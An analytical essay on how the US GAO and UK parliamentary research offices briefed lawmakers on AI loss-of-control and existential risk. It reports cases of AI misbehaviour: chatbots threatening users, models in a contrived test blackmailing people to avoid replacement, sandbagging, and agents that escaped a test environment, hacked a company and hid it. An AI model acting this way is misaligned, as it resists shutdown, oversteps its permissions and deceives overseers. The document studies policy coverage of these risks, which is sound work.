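GAO's technology assessments end with "policy options" instead of the recommendations found in its audits. Each option is something policymakers could do, listed with its advantages and drawbacks, and the list can include doing nothing new. GAO addresses the options to Congress, agencies, states, universities and industry, so no specific person or body has to respond. It addresses audit recommendations to a named official and checks for years whether the official acts on them. Between 2019 and early 2025, GAO's science team made 210 recommendations in its audits. Agencies agreed with 194 and had carried out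 94.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) applies different evidence standards to different types of publication. Its audits follow government auditing standards, which require "sufficient, appropriate evidence to provide a reasonable basis for our findings and conclusions". "Sufficient" refers to the amount of evidence, and "appropriate" to its relevance, validity and reliability. Technology assessments follow GAO's own Quality Assurance Framework, which uses nearly the same words and also requires GAO to discuss the limitations of the work. Spotlights include a notice that they are not audit products and that GAO may revise them as the science advances.

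In both audits and assessments, GAO staff judge evidence against the study's stated objectives. If the objective is to describe what companies do, GAO needs evidence only of what they do. It can therefore fully meet its standard in reporting that a company tests its models for a dangerous ability, without any evidence about whether models have that ability or what would happen if they did.

### The series on generative AI

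GAO's first report, *Generative AI Technologies and Their Commercial Applications* (2024), opened by stating that generative AI may "present risks to national security and the environment", alongside lost jobs and disinformation, but gave no example of the security risk there. Two pages in, GAO defined frontier models as the most advanced foundation models, which developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. It wrote that these "may pose increased risks", but the risks it meant concerned "fact checking or contextual awareness of outputs and responses". A member who read this would think the problem with the most advanced models is that they make mistakes. Seven months before the report, the United States had signed the Bletchley declaration, which mentioned catastrophic harm from the same class of models.

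GAO warned that larger models may have "emergent" abilities, which nobody could predict from smaller models and which may not show until a model is finished or in use. Arguments about loss of control depend on this idea, but GAO, like CRS a year before, presented it as a feature of the technology and did not explain what it means for safety testing. GAO also said that it had not independently confirmed the uses of AI it described, and it listed among its key takeaways that benefits and risks were "still unclear for many applications".

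The second report, *Generative AI Training, Development, and Deployment Considerations* (2024), goes further. Its third page covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. GAO reported that several developers test their models for "autonomous replication", for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for the ability to carry out cyberattacks. It added that President Biden's 2023 order on AI had identified the same areas.

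Autonomous replication means that a model copies itself to other computers and keeps running without human help. It is one of the abilities researchers most associate with loss of control, because switching off one machine would no longer stop the system. GAO did not define the term or explain why a company would test for it. It gave several pages, with diagrams, to prompt injection, jailbreaks and data poisoning, which people use to attack or manipulate models. Those attacks were already happening, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that sets technical standards, had catalogued them.

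GAO's October report discusses dangerous capabilities in the body but not in the key takeaways. Its evidence that developers test for these capabilities is that they "state" they do. It attributes these claims to the developers but otherwise hedges them little. GAO told readers that it "did not evaluate the efficacy of these practices", and reported that developers say their own models are not fully reliable. A member of Congress would learn from the report that companies look for these dangers, but not what they found.

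The fourth report, *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), is an audit that shows the kind of evidence GAO is comfortable using. GAO's staff checked the AI project inventories filed by eleven agencies for duplicates and missing entries, judged them reliable enough for an overview, and found that generative AI projects had risen from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. The report discusses risk in a few sentences, citing a NIST document on the risks that generative AI creates or worsens and giving data privacy as its example. The first risk on NIST's list is easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Privacy was a sensible example for a report on government offices, where a leak of health records is the more likely accident, but similar choices across the series leave catastrophic risks with less attention.

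### "Loss of control" in the April 2025 assessment

The third report, *Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects* (2025), came closest to addressing the question the senators had asked. GAO identified five risks and challenges for people and society. One was "unsafe systems", whose outputs compromise safety because they are inaccurate, undesirable or helpful to someone with bad intentions. This category includes catastrophic misuse, such as getting help with making a weapon, but also wrong answers about medicine.

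Press accounts say the report illustrates "loss of control" with a chatbot that threatened its users. The best-known such case is the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, which told some people it could expose them or ruin their reputations. Within two weeks Microsoft had limited the length of conversations, and the threats largely stopped. Microsoft's engineers could change or withdraw the system at any time, so this was not a loss of control by the strict definition that Bengio and colleagues use.

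The incident also does not meet the three conditions that Bengio and colleagues set. A threat in a chat window is weak evidence of a propensity to undermine human control, and it is no evidence of capability or opportunity, since the chatbot could not do what it threatened.

An example like this would appeal to an auditor because it has a date, witnesses and a transcript that a reviewer can check. Safety researchers use "loss of control" to mean something they forecast for more capable systems, which can't be checked that way. If a report gives the incident the same name, readers won't realize that researchers are warning about something else. A senator could reasonably conclude that loss of control has already happened, that it was embarrassing, and that the company fixed it in two weeks. A researcher who later testified that loss of control could kill people would seem to be exaggerating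 a familiar problem.

The Bing incident still has some value as evidence. The chatbot's behaviour surprised Microsoft, and a company that cannot predict what its chatbot will type may face worse surprises from systems that can act. But for the incident to support the forecast, a briefing has to explain that connection and say how large the gap is between a rude chatbot and a system that nobody can stop.

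### What the companies did not disclose

In April 2025, GAO said it was difficult to make "definitive statements" about the five risks because generative AI was changing fast and private developers "do not disclose some key technical information". The environmental half of the report also lacked data. Companies were generally not reporting how much energy and water generative AI used, most estimates covered only the energy used in training, and there were few estimates of water use. MeriTalk repeated GAO's explanation that estimates varied so much "because of a lack of available data".

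The staff had already faced this obstacle while working on the October 2024 report. None of the developers they met would give details of their training data beyond what was in public documents, and GAO concluded that it could not evaluate how well the companies applied their own safety and privacy policies to that data. The law gives GAO a right to see federal agencies' records but no general right to a private developer's test results, so GAO depends on what companies choose to show it. The companies have commercial reasons to withhold the most worrying results.

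The policy options in GAO's April 2025 report treat AI's effects on the environment and on people differently. One environmental option is to improve data collection and reporting, with developers providing figures on energy, carbon and water. For effects on people, the options are to keep the status quo, to encourage the use of existing AI frameworks, and to share best practices and set standards. GAO named secrecy as one reason it could not assess the risks to people. It thought that frameworks might increase transparency, but none of the options for effects on people would have developers report what their safety tests found.

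GAO also used forecasts. In the April 2025 report it cited an International Energy Agency estimate that data centres could use 6% of US electricity in 2026, up from about 4% in 2022. In the July report it wrote that generative AI could add trillions of dollars to the world economy over a decade, but noted that estimates were highly variable. GAO seems to have accepted a forecast if it was a number from an established forecaster. Forecasts of loss of control are mostly arguments, and the numbers people attach to them vary widely.

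### A blackmail test on two pages

GAO gave its clearest account of misalignment in a Spotlight, its least formal kind of publication. *AI Agents* (September 2025) explains systems that can act on a user's behalf, for example by processing a customer's return instead of only answering a question about it. The first item under "Challenges" is "Unintended consequences and oversight", where GAO wrote that agents could misread a user's goal or act unethically to achieve one. It gave a one-sentence example of a test in which agents "tried to blackmail humans to avoid being shut down".

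GAO placed the test well, since unintended consequences also appear among the key takeaways on the first page, and described it without hedges such as "some experts argue". The sourcing is poor, however. GAO did not say who ran the test, and the only reference in the Spotlight is an October 2024 paper by Helen Toner and colleagues. The best-known blackmail tests came later than that paper. Anthropic published them in May and June 2025, after giving models control of a fictional company's email. The models learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair, and the researchers had built the scenario so that the models had few ways besides blackmail to avoid replacement.

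The Spotlight does not mention that the people were invented and the situation contrived. One member may therefore believe that an AI system has blackmailed real employees, while another may dismiss the result after learning that it came from a simulation. Two more sentences could have explained the setup and made the test more informative. The result shows that models from a leading company would choose blackmail under pressure, and the setup shows how much pressure the researchers applied. Together, they are far better evidence of how models are inclined to behave than a chatbot's threats.

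The Spotlight also gave readers a reason to think that agents were not yet dangerous, citing a study in which the best agent finished only about 30% of software development tasks on its own. GAO then quoted a forecast that agents may make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, which it attributed only to "one organization." It included no forecast of what might go wrong if agents were widely used. GAO did note that many existing ways of evaluating AI do not suit agents because they ignore how agents interact with the systems around them, a point that safety researchers would endorse.

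### Incidents and undercover tests in 2026

The 30% figure describes the agents of 2025. GAO's November 2026 technology assessment, *AI and Cybersecurity*, listed as an emerging trend the use of agents to carry out several stages of a cyberattack with minimal human input. Its evidence included two incidents from that year. In February, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services in a widespread campaign against devices with weak passwords. In June, investigators found that attackers had used several agents in a test laboratory to look for new techniques in security research, try them against security products and report the results.

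GAO credited these cases to its "analysis of industry reporting" and wrote "reportedly" where it relied on others. Much of that reporting comes from security companies, which sell protection against the attacks they describe. GAO still used it in an assessment for Congress, which suggests that it counts an incident as evidence of misuse if someone outside the government has investigated and dated it, even if GAO has not verified the incident itself.

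GAO also began to produce its own evidence. On 18 November 2026 it released *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). GAO explained in a video the same day that its staff had gone undercover to see whether some of the leading AI platforms would help plan an attack, and the title gives the result. Audit offices have long done this kind of testing. In 2023, for example, GAO bought 12 brands of prenatal supplements, had a laboratory test them, and found that 11 did not fully match their labels. The covert tests avoid the problem of missing data, because anyone can use a public chatbot and GAO needs no company's permission to report what it did.

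This is much stronger evidence than the October 2024 report offered, when GAO could only repeat what developers told it about their own tests. Investigators can test for misuse undercover by posing as attackers, but it is harder to see how they could do the same for loss of control. GAO could run a public model through a contrived scenario like the blackmail test, but the most capable models are often unreleased.

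GAO's other work from 2026 dealt with nearer-term concerns. In *A Framework to Assess U.S. Competitiveness and Inform Policy Options* (2026), it gave job losses and energy consumption as examples of the risks of deploying AI. In October it audited the Pentagon's responsible AI programme in *Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD* (2026). It found problems with collaboration and staffing in the office that runs the programme, which is supposed to keep military AI safe and trustworthy. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, some involving automatic target recognition and agents. GAO recommended that the office define roles in its coordinating forum and address its workforce needs.

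### Magnitude and probability

*DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, an audit GAO published in December 2024, is its fullest account of what it thinks a risk assessment should contain. President Biden's order of October 2023 had given federal agencies 90 days to assess the risks of AI in the systems that supply essentials such as power, water and food. Nine agencies sent the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) 17 assessments, covering 16 sectors and the election system. GAO began the audit on its own authority and judged every assessment against six activities it drew from federal guidance and checked with specialists, including some at DHS.

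| What the assessment should do | Fully done, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Document its method | 15 |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 |
| Identify potential risks, including how likely they are | 0 |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 |
| Match those measures to particular risks | 0 |

The fourth activity combines an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences into a measure GAO called the level of risk. GAO found that none of the 17 assessments had such a measure. Most described threats, weaknesses and the possible impact, but only one included likelihood. The last activity failed partly because agencies that had not worked out which risks were largest could not easily match their precautions to them.

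GAO's finding easily met its evidence standard because its staff could check whether each of 17 documents included an estimate of likelihood. They had to show only that agencies had not measured whether AI endangers the power grid, not that it does. This is a useful way for an auditor to raise a risk it cannot assess, and it led to a recommendation that DHS accepted.

The agencies had some excuses. They complained about the 90-day deadline, and the DHS template had not asked for likelihood. Officials at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that coordinated the work, also said that there was little historical data on AI in these sectors and that this might continue. GAO treated the first two as problems that better guidance and more time would solve, but a new template cannot provide data on accidents that have not happened.

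The requirement is hard to apply to catastrophic risk because estimates of the probability can differ so widely. The magnitude of human extinction is not in dispute, at about 8 billion deaths. But if one expert puts the probability at 1 in 20 and another at 1 in 100,000, the expected toll is 400 million deaths on the first estimate and 80,000 on the second. The first figure is larger than the toll of any war, and the second is smaller than the worldwide toll of an ordinary flu season. An agency's figure would therefore depend mostly on which expert it asked.

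GAO did not require agencies to multiply likelihood by impact, and the template that CISA issued in August 2024 allowed percentages or rankings. An agency could write "severe impact, low likelihood" and complete the form. But "low" hides the same disagreement, because both experts might choose that word. An assessment that gave the full range and explained why the experts differ would be more honest, and GAO's definition does not rule it out. But officials with 90 days to fill in 17 forms are more likely to guess a rank or leave the danger off the list, and writing "unknown" would probably have counted against them.

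GAO's definitions of likelihood and impact are also poorly suited to measuring loss of control. They follow cybersecurity practice, and GAO's sources included a 2012 NIST guide to assessing risks in information systems. Likelihood is the probability that a given threat can exploit a given vulnerability, and impact is the harm from the disclosure, alteration or destruction of information, or from a system becoming unavailable. These definitions work well when a hacker breaks into a water company. When the danger is the company's own AI system pursuing the wrong goal, it is unclear what the vulnerability is, and the harm may be that the system remains available when people want it off. Agencies did touch on the subject. CISA's risk categories included design failures that cause "unintended behavior harmful to critical infrastructure", and one agency listed kill switches among its precautions,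 though for use if a system was compromised.

GAO did not apply the same test to its own work. In its April 2025 assessment, four months after faulting the agencies, it told Congress that the risks of generative AI were "unknown or unclear". An agency has to decide which pumps to protect first, whereas a technology assessment only has to inform. Even so, members could conclude from the audit that a risk assessment is unfinished without a probability, and from the technology assessment that GAO could not supply one either. The audit also repeated GAO's earlier warning that AI was developing at a pace "at which we cannot afford to be reactive". In GAO's podcast *Artificial Intelligence Could Improve Critical Infrastructure Services, But It Comes with Risks* (2024), David Hinchman, one of the directors in charge, spoke of the need to examine AI risk from every angle. GAO will find it hard to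 avoid being reactive or to examine every angle because it relies mainly on incidents as evidence.

There is a good case for requiring probability estimates for ordinary dangers. Without them, officials tend to rank risks by how frightening they sound and spend money on the vivid ones. The requirement also shows which probabilities nobody has tried to estimate. Risk specialists disagree about whether it suits dangers that have no precedent.

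The agencies have not yet had to meet it. DHS promised new guidance by 31 March 2025, but in January 2025, when the second round of assessments was due, President Trump rescinded the order that required them. DHS later told GAO that another order had paused the wider infrastructure policy for review. GAO's online record of the audit listed the recommendation as still open as of February 2026 and said DHS expected to finish by 31 March 2027.

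## How did the UK Parliament's research offices cover existential risk from AI?

Three offices in the UK Parliament have written about AI for members: POST, the House of Commons Library and the House of Lords Library. Unlike GAO, their researchers cannot audit a department or send staff undercover to question a chatbot. They read, consult specialists and summarise, so what they tell members about existential risk depends heavily on which papers they read and whom they ask.

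### What sets each office to work

POST's researchers begin with a literature review. Under POST's *Editorial policy*, they often also interview people from universities, industry, government and charities, and outside experts may review the draft. But in the acknowledgements of its briefings, POST describes the work as externally peer reviewed. The author and the Head of POST decide what to include. Reviewers have no veto, and a briefing may not reflect their views.

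POST says the interviews help authors to map the evidence and to "balance the interests of different stakeholders". Balancing interests suits a dispute between employers and unions, where each side wants something and an author can be fair by giving each a hearing. It works badly for extinction risk, where people mostly disagree about whether the danger is real. Giving each camp a sentence doesn't tell members which has the better evidence.

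POST does not normally revise what it has published. An MP who opens a POSTbrief from 2023 therefore reads what its author knew then, with a general warning that briefings may be out of date. This is a bigger problem for papers on AI than for those on slower-moving subjects such as birth rates, which can stay useful for years.

In principle, POST is the office best placed to write early about a danger. Its staff look for emerging subjects and choose topics based partly on research advances, as well as on parliamentary business and members' questions, so they do not have to wait for a bill or a ministerial speech. POST mainly supports select committees, the cross-party groups of members that scrutinise government departments and run inquiries lasting months.

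The libraries work much closer to the parliamentary calendar. The Lords Library's two main briefings on AI risk both open with the wording of a motion or question that peers were about to debate, so the library chose neither the subject nor the deadline. The Commons Library publishes both debate papers and standing introductions. In December 2026 its list of technology briefings included papers for debates on digital exclusion and the regulator Ofcom, as well as introductions to data centres, cryptoassets and AI regulation.

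### Two words in POSTbrief 57

POST published its main explanation of AI, *Artificial intelligence: An explainer* (POSTbrief 57; Gajjar, 2023), on 14 December 2023, six weeks after the Bletchley summit. It first mentions existential risk on page 8, in the third of nine bullets listing harms and ethical issues, between false information and data security. The whole entry reads "potential existential risks". In a footnote, Devyani Gajjar quotes a definition from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, "risks that could lead to human extinction or civilisational collapse."

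The nine headings in the briefing's "Concerns" chapter cover training data, environmental costs, chip supply, invented facts, deepfakes, lack of transparency, the economy, UK skills shortages, and the working conditions of people in Kenya who labelled data for ChatGPT. Existential risk has no heading, and the two-page overview, which is all many members will read, also leaves it out of its list of concerns.

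The term appears once more, in the passage on transparency, where Gajjar wrote that the difficulty of explaining a model's outputs raises concerns about fairness, safety, liability and "potential existential risks when using AI", particularly in high-risk settings such as healthcare. An opaque diagnostic tool might kill patients, but it is very unlikely to end civilisation. Opacity is relevant to loss of control, because developers who cannot see how a model reaches its decisions may not notice that it is pursuing the wrong goal. Gajjar did not make that connection, so a reader could take "existential" to mean serious harm to patients.

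The last chapter, "Perceptions of AI", discusses the systems that people who warn of extinction worry about. Its first half reports public opinion, drawing on a survey of 4,000 British adults and other research. In the second half, Gajjar wrote that experts had "varying opinions" on whether and when artificial general intelligence and superintelligence were achievable. A Microsoft paper had claimed that some new models were more generally intelligent than earlier ones, which others disputed.

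It was fair to label views on existential risk as opinion, since nobody had built a superintelligent system in 2023 and there was only opinion to report. But Gajjar treated economic forecasts differently, though they are also beliefs about the future. The overview gives McKinsey's estimate that generative AI could add between $2.6 trillion and $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. The chapter on concerns gives PwC's estimate that 7% of UK jobs face a high probability of automation within five years, rising to just under 30% after 20 years. Like GAO, POST was more comfortable with a forecast when a well-known firm had put a number on it.

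The page 8 bullet is thinly sourced. The footnote cites the Cambridge centre only for a definition. Gajjar gave nine references for the list of nine harms as a whole, among them a Commons committee's interim report, a Stanford survey of large models and a paper on inequality in surgery, so readers cannot tell which reference supports which harm. Gajjar also reported that 28 countries had agreed the Bletchley declaration, but did not mention that it recognised a potential for catastrophic harm.

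The coverage of misuse was slightly more specific. In a passage on whether developers should publish their models' code, Gajjar wrote that some experts feared misuse of the most advanced models, "such as cyber-attacks on national infrastructure". This identifies an actor, a means and a target. The passages on existential risk identify none of these, and they do not mention that anyone disputes the risk.

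But POSTbrief 57 is a technical explainer, and Gajjar promised that a second paper would cover policy. Both mentions of existential risk include a reference to that second paper.

### Whom POST asked in January 2024

The second paper, POSTnote 708, came out the following month. Its key points list implications for security, privacy, transparency, liability, labour rights, intellectual property and disinformation, and "some risks and benefits to democracy more widely". They do not mention existential risk, loss of control or the Bletchley summit. They do mention that some stakeholders wanted a legal right to human intervention, which would let a person turned down by an algorithm ask for a human to review the decision. This right does not concern whether anyone could switch off an advanced system.

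POST thanked 19 people by name for interviews and reviews. Three work at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, two at the Mozilla Foundation, and two at Google or its laboratory Google DeepMind. One each comes from the Trades Union Congress, the civil liberties group Liberty and the legal charity Public Law Project. Most of the rest are academics. Eight of the 19 also reviewed the draft, as did members of POST's board.

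The key points match the expertise on this list quite closely. They cover labour rights and intellectual property, and the list includes a union official and Hayleigh Bosher of Brunel University, an intellectual property specialist who reviewed the draft. Outsiders cannot tell whether the interviewees shaped the scope or POST chose them to fit a scope it had already settled. Nobody on the list comes from the Cambridge centre that POST had cited a month earlier, the Center for AI Safety, or the AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up in November to test advanced models. One of the reviewers, Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, had argued in *New Scientist* in 2023 that claims about existential risk distract from harms AI is already causing. The closest thing to a counterweight was Conor Griffin of Google DeepMind, whose chief executive had signed the extinction statement.

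POST may have spoken to others, since it introduced the names with "including". The people it named were sensible choices for a paper on how ordinary law applies to AI that screens job applicants or assesses benefit claims. But in the explainer, Gajjar left existential risk to the policy paper, and the policy paper's key points omit it. POST's rules allow an author to omit a subject without giving a reason, so a member who notices the gap cannot know whether the author judged the evidence too weak, thought the subject belonged elsewhere or ran out of space.

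POST did not fill the gap quickly. Its *Digital technologies* page lists its publications in this field from February 2025 to March 2026. Only one has AI as the subject of its title, a POSTnote on employment from December 2025. Others cover cyber resilience, data centres, quantum computing and brain implants. No title refers to catastrophic risk or loss of control, although the first full International AI Safety Report had come out just before the period began. POST has eight researchers and cannot cover every subject. It is free to choose a subject because the research has developed, but research on these risks did not prompt a paper in this period.

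### From a Forbes list to a question in the Lords

The House of Lords Library wrote about existential risk before POST did, for a debate on 24 July 2023. Lord Ravensdale, a peer with no party allegiance, had tabled a motion to take note of advanced AI, its risks and possible regulation. The motion was so broad that the Library's researchers had to find their own way of organising the risks. They used a list of 15 from a Forbes website article by the futurist Bernard Marr.

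Existential risks come last on the briefing's list, after privacy, job losses and "loss of human connection". The entry refers to artificial general intelligence that surpasses human intelligence and "raises long term risks for the future of humanity". The briefing then returns to misinformation, which is two places higher on the list, and its possible effect on the 2024 elections. The researchers also asked ChatGPT to define the main forms of AI and printed its six-part answer, which is much longer than the entry on existential risks.

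Marr was a weak source for peers to rely on. The extinction statement, signed by far better-known people, was already seven weeks old. Gajjar's list of harms in POSTbrief 57 cites the Lords briefing among its nine references, so an MP who followed the notes on "potential existential risks" could have ended up at Marr's list in Forbes.

Events outside Parliament changed how seriously the subject was taken. On 16 October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, gave his annual speech on threats to the country. Most of it concerned terrorists and hostile states, but he added that the service needed to look ahead to "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". LBC reported that he mentioned the danger of hype, denied that he was "forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios" and called himself a tech optimist, but thought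 it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm. LBC's report nevertheless opened by describing spies tackling "rogue" AI.

McCallum offered no evidence that AI might evade control, and did not claim to have any. He argued that security agencies should think about a danger before it arrives. But he was a senior official with no product to sell and no campaign to promote, and members could quote him without sounding alarmist. On 9 December an MP asked the technology secretary about mitigating these risks and repeated his phrase word for word, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, quoted the same phrase in a question for a short debate on 8 January 2026. He asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI "safe and controllable", but did not include McCallum's caveats.

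The Lords Library now had to write a briefing solely about loss of control, so its researchers did not have to decide whether the subject deserved a heading or how it ranked against deepfakes. The debate came twelve weeks after the speech, whereas three years of open letters, summits and scientific reviews had not led to a POST briefing on the subject. Better evidence also helped, since researchers in 2026 could draw on a full international review and on laboratory experiments that did not exist in July 2023. But POST's researchers could read the same material in 2025 and wrote about employment instead.

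### The briefing for 8 January 2026

The House of Lords Library's briefing gave peers a far better account of existential risk from AI than any the three offices had given before. The briefing, which takes about 15 minutes to read, quotes McCallum at length, including his caveats, and then uses the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report to explain how people might lose control of AI.

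The research offices described two ways people could lose control of AI. In passive loss of control, people stop supervising AI systems properly because the systems' decisions are too fast or complex to follow, because they trust automated decisions too much, or because they feel they must keep up with competitors who are automating. In active loss of control, the AI system itself undermines human control, either because someone designed it to or because it is misaligned. The briefing explains misalignment, deception and "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do.

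The Lords Library illustrated misalignment with the blackmail experiment that GAO had mentioned without a source or any account of the setup. The Library named the study in a footnote and explained that researchers had "stress tested" the models in a "hypothetical corporate environment". These details allow a peer to judge how much weight to give the result.

The footnote to the briefing's first statement that "some experts argue" future systems could evade control is weaker. It cites a government paper on AI agents and page 7 of POSTbrief 57, where Gajjar explained that some AI systems make decisions without a human's ongoing control. The note was probably also meant to support the preceding sentences on what autonomy means, but a peer who checked the POST reference for the experts' argument would find only a definition.

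The section on likelihood and impact has nine sentences. Its sources are two editions of the international review's findings, the December 2025 trends report of the AI Security Institute (the renamed AI Safety Institute), a 2023 paper by the Government Office for Science, and a pair of press articles. In order, the sentences make these claims:

| Claim, shortened | Source given | Date of source |
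|---|---|---|
| Experts agree that AI cannot currently undermine human control | International AI Safety Report and its first update | January and October 2025 |
| Some systems show rudimentary abilities to undermine oversight | International AI Safety Report | January 2025 |
| Some abilities needed to evade control are improving | AI Security Institute | December 2025 |
| Nobody knows how fast these abilities will advance, or whether AI would use them | Government Office for Science | October 2023 |
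| Experts therefore disagree about when, if ever, the risk will be significant | None | |
| The impact would depend on the system's powers and objectives | Government Office for Science | October 2023 |
| Some experts see an existential risk if AI controlled weapons or financial systems | Government Office for Science and International AI Safety Report | October 2023 and January 2025 |
| There is debate about existential risk from superintelligent AI | Two press articles | July 2023 and October 2025 |
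| Uncertainty about the risk makes policy difficult | International AI Safety Report | January 2025 |

The first three sentences are the best writing on loss of control in any of these briefings. They describe what experts agreed on, then early signs of trouble, then the direction of change, and they name the bodies responsible. Only the first sentence reports a consensus, and it is reassuring. The word "currently" covered evidence gathered up to October 2025, and the AI incidents of the following summer soon cast doubt on whether it still applied.

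The fourth sentence is in the present tense, but its source was more than two years old. Since then, researchers had started testing whether models would use such abilities when they had a motive, and the briefing had described one of those tests a few paragraphs earlier. It is still true that nobody knows how models will behave outside the laboratory, but a peer would have learned more if the briefing had connected that test's blackmail result to this sentence.

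The fifth sentence has no source, and its "therefore" is doubtful. It implies that experts disagree because the data are missing. That explains some of it, but experts who have read the same studies still differ about what future systems could do, and more data on current systems might not settle that soon. The sentence also doesn't indicate how many experts take each side.

The eighth sentence is about extinction, though it doesn't use the word, and it has the weakest sources. One is a *Time* article calling for a movement to prohibit superintelligence. Its author, Andrea Miotti, runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for such a prohibition. The briefing covers ControlAI in a later section, citing the same article, but doesn't identify Miotti as a campaigner in the eighth sentence. The other source is an *Economist* article whose headline calls fears of existential risk overdone. Its lead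 author, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, works on AI at Google. The two articles show that there is a debate, which is all the sentence claims, but they don't help a peer decide who is right, and both come from people with a stake in the answer.

The Lords Library briefing also quotes the government, but it omits a stronger sentence from the AI Security Institute's December 2025 report. The institute wrote that, in a worst case, unintended behaviour by AI models could lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". Westminster Brief records that a peer read out the passage in a debate later in 2026. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, had used nearly the same sentence in his answer to the MP's question on 17 December, the day before the report came out, but without the words "worst-case", "catastrophic" and "irreversible". The briefing quotes his added remark that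 the possibility is "taken seriously by many experts" and, from the institute, a milder line about improving abilities.

The researchers may have preferred findings about present systems to a statement about the worst that could happen, which would be reasonable in a section on likelihood. But the section also covers impact, and there the institute's sentence would have been more useful than either press article because it described the harm itself and came from a public body that tests these models.

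### "Insufficient evidence to rule out"

Three of the nine sentences rely on the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, a paper by the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers. The office's staff wrote it for the Bletchley summit as an annex to a longer discussion document, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, and consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. The review panel for *Frontier AI* had eight members, including Bengio and Narayanan, who disagree about how seriously to take the risk of extinction.

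They wrote that, given the uncertainty, there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat if it was misaligned, misused or badly controlled. They added that "many experts see this as highly unlikely", and that the AI would have to outpace the measures against it, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off.

The first of these sentences is weaker than it sounds. The evidence was bound to be insufficient, because no experiment in 2023 could have ruled out what machines that did not yet exist might do. An official could write the same about many remote dangers. Ministers also need the second sentence, for how probable the experts thought the threat was, and the third, for what to watch for. The second is imprecise, because "many" could mean 15 of the 50 experts or 45.

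POST had access to all three sentences. Gajjar cited the Government Office for Science repeatedly in POSTbrief 57, and ended the passage on future AI by writing that its risks depend on capabilities, use, "geopolitics, access, ownership, safety measures and public attitudes". The last five items match a list in the office's executive summary, but Gajjar did not use the next paragraph of that summary, which covers existential threat. The office's paper could also have made the remark about "varying opinions" on general intelligence more precise, since the experts' estimates it reports for the arrival of a first system ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never.

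The Lords Library went further into the paper in January 2026. It kept one condition, that the AI would need to control systems such as weapons or finance, and attributed the claim to "some experts". It dropped both "highly unlikely" and "insufficient evidence to rule out". Peers therefore did not learn that the government's own scientific advisers had declined to rule out an existential threat, or that many of the people they consulted had thought it very improbable. The omissions favoured neither camp, but they replaced two fairly definite statements with one vague one.

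The researchers left out "highly unlikely" but relied on the same paper for what "is not known" about future capabilities. One argument for the omission was that the judgement dated from 2023 and the technology had moved on, but the statement they used was just as likely to be out of date. They could have included both and given the year.

The paper contains another warning that neither office passed on. Its writers noted that many of the experts who expected general intelligence soon had a commercial interest in it, and that companies' need for investment and users was "highly likely to influence" what they told the public and officials. This warning could help members weigh statements by the heads of AI companies. It would not refute the extinction claim, because plenty of signatories to the 2023 statement had no company to promote, but it would help members distinguish those signatories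 from people with a commercial interest.

### Two new briefings in late 2026

On 12 October 2026, the Commons Library published *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a standing introduction to the subject. Its summary begins with the disagreement among researchers over what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them. Elizabeth Rough also distinguishes two schools, one that tests models for reliability and security before release and one that examines the setting in which people use them.

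Rough discussed the risks in a familiar order of bias, misuse and catastrophic risk. On misuse, Rough wrote in the Library's own voice that AI makes cybercrime quicker and easier, and could help someone develop a weapon such as an engineered virus. Rough described companies' safeguards as "not infallible". On catastrophic risk, Rough reported continuing debate about whether artificial superintelligence is possible and whether anyone could control it, and wrote that "it has been argued" that such a system could threaten humanity's existence if it did not share human values.

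The phrase doesn't identify who made the argument. Online, it links to a *Guardian* article from September 2026 about Anthropic researchers and human extinction. The next sentence, about slowing the pace of development, links to an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Members who do not click the links will not know that both sources concern the same company, or that it develops the technology. Warnings from a company's own researchers about its product are interesting evidence, and it would have been easy to name them.

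Even so, two things in this summary are new. Rough discussed human extinction, as a subject that governments and developers were considering, in the main text of an introduction written for any MP, without a scheduled debate to prompt it. Rough also reported an actual case from the summer of 2026, in which agents running on an OpenAI model broke out of their testing environment during an internal test and got online. They then hacked Hugging Face, a machine learning company, and tried to hide what they had done. The summary states this as fact and links to OpenAI's account.

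The summary mentions the incident in its section on governance, as the reason the government had announced a new team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The section on risks and harms omits it, and discusses uncontrollable AI only as a hypothetical superintelligence. A member who read only that section would conclude that loss of control requires an AI smarter than any human. None of the three conditions that Bengio and colleagues set for loss of control (capability, propensity and opportunity) requires superintelligence, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were far from superintelligent. The summary would have been more useful if it had discussed the incident and the hypothetical together.

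Here too the briefing followed an official statement. Rough introduced the incidents by quoting the government's words in the Commons on 7 September, that agents had taken "consequential actions beyond what their operators intended". Narayan (2026) told members in a written statement that day, *Artificial intelligence update*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had all reported such cases. In each, the operators had set a task and left the agent alone for hours or days, and the agent had chosen its own method.

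The day after the Library's briefing came out, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry into the subject with evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Select committees are POST's main clients, and its planned work might serve this one. By October 2026, POST had listed future research on which AI models developers are making, what the models will be able to do, and "how safe will they be?"

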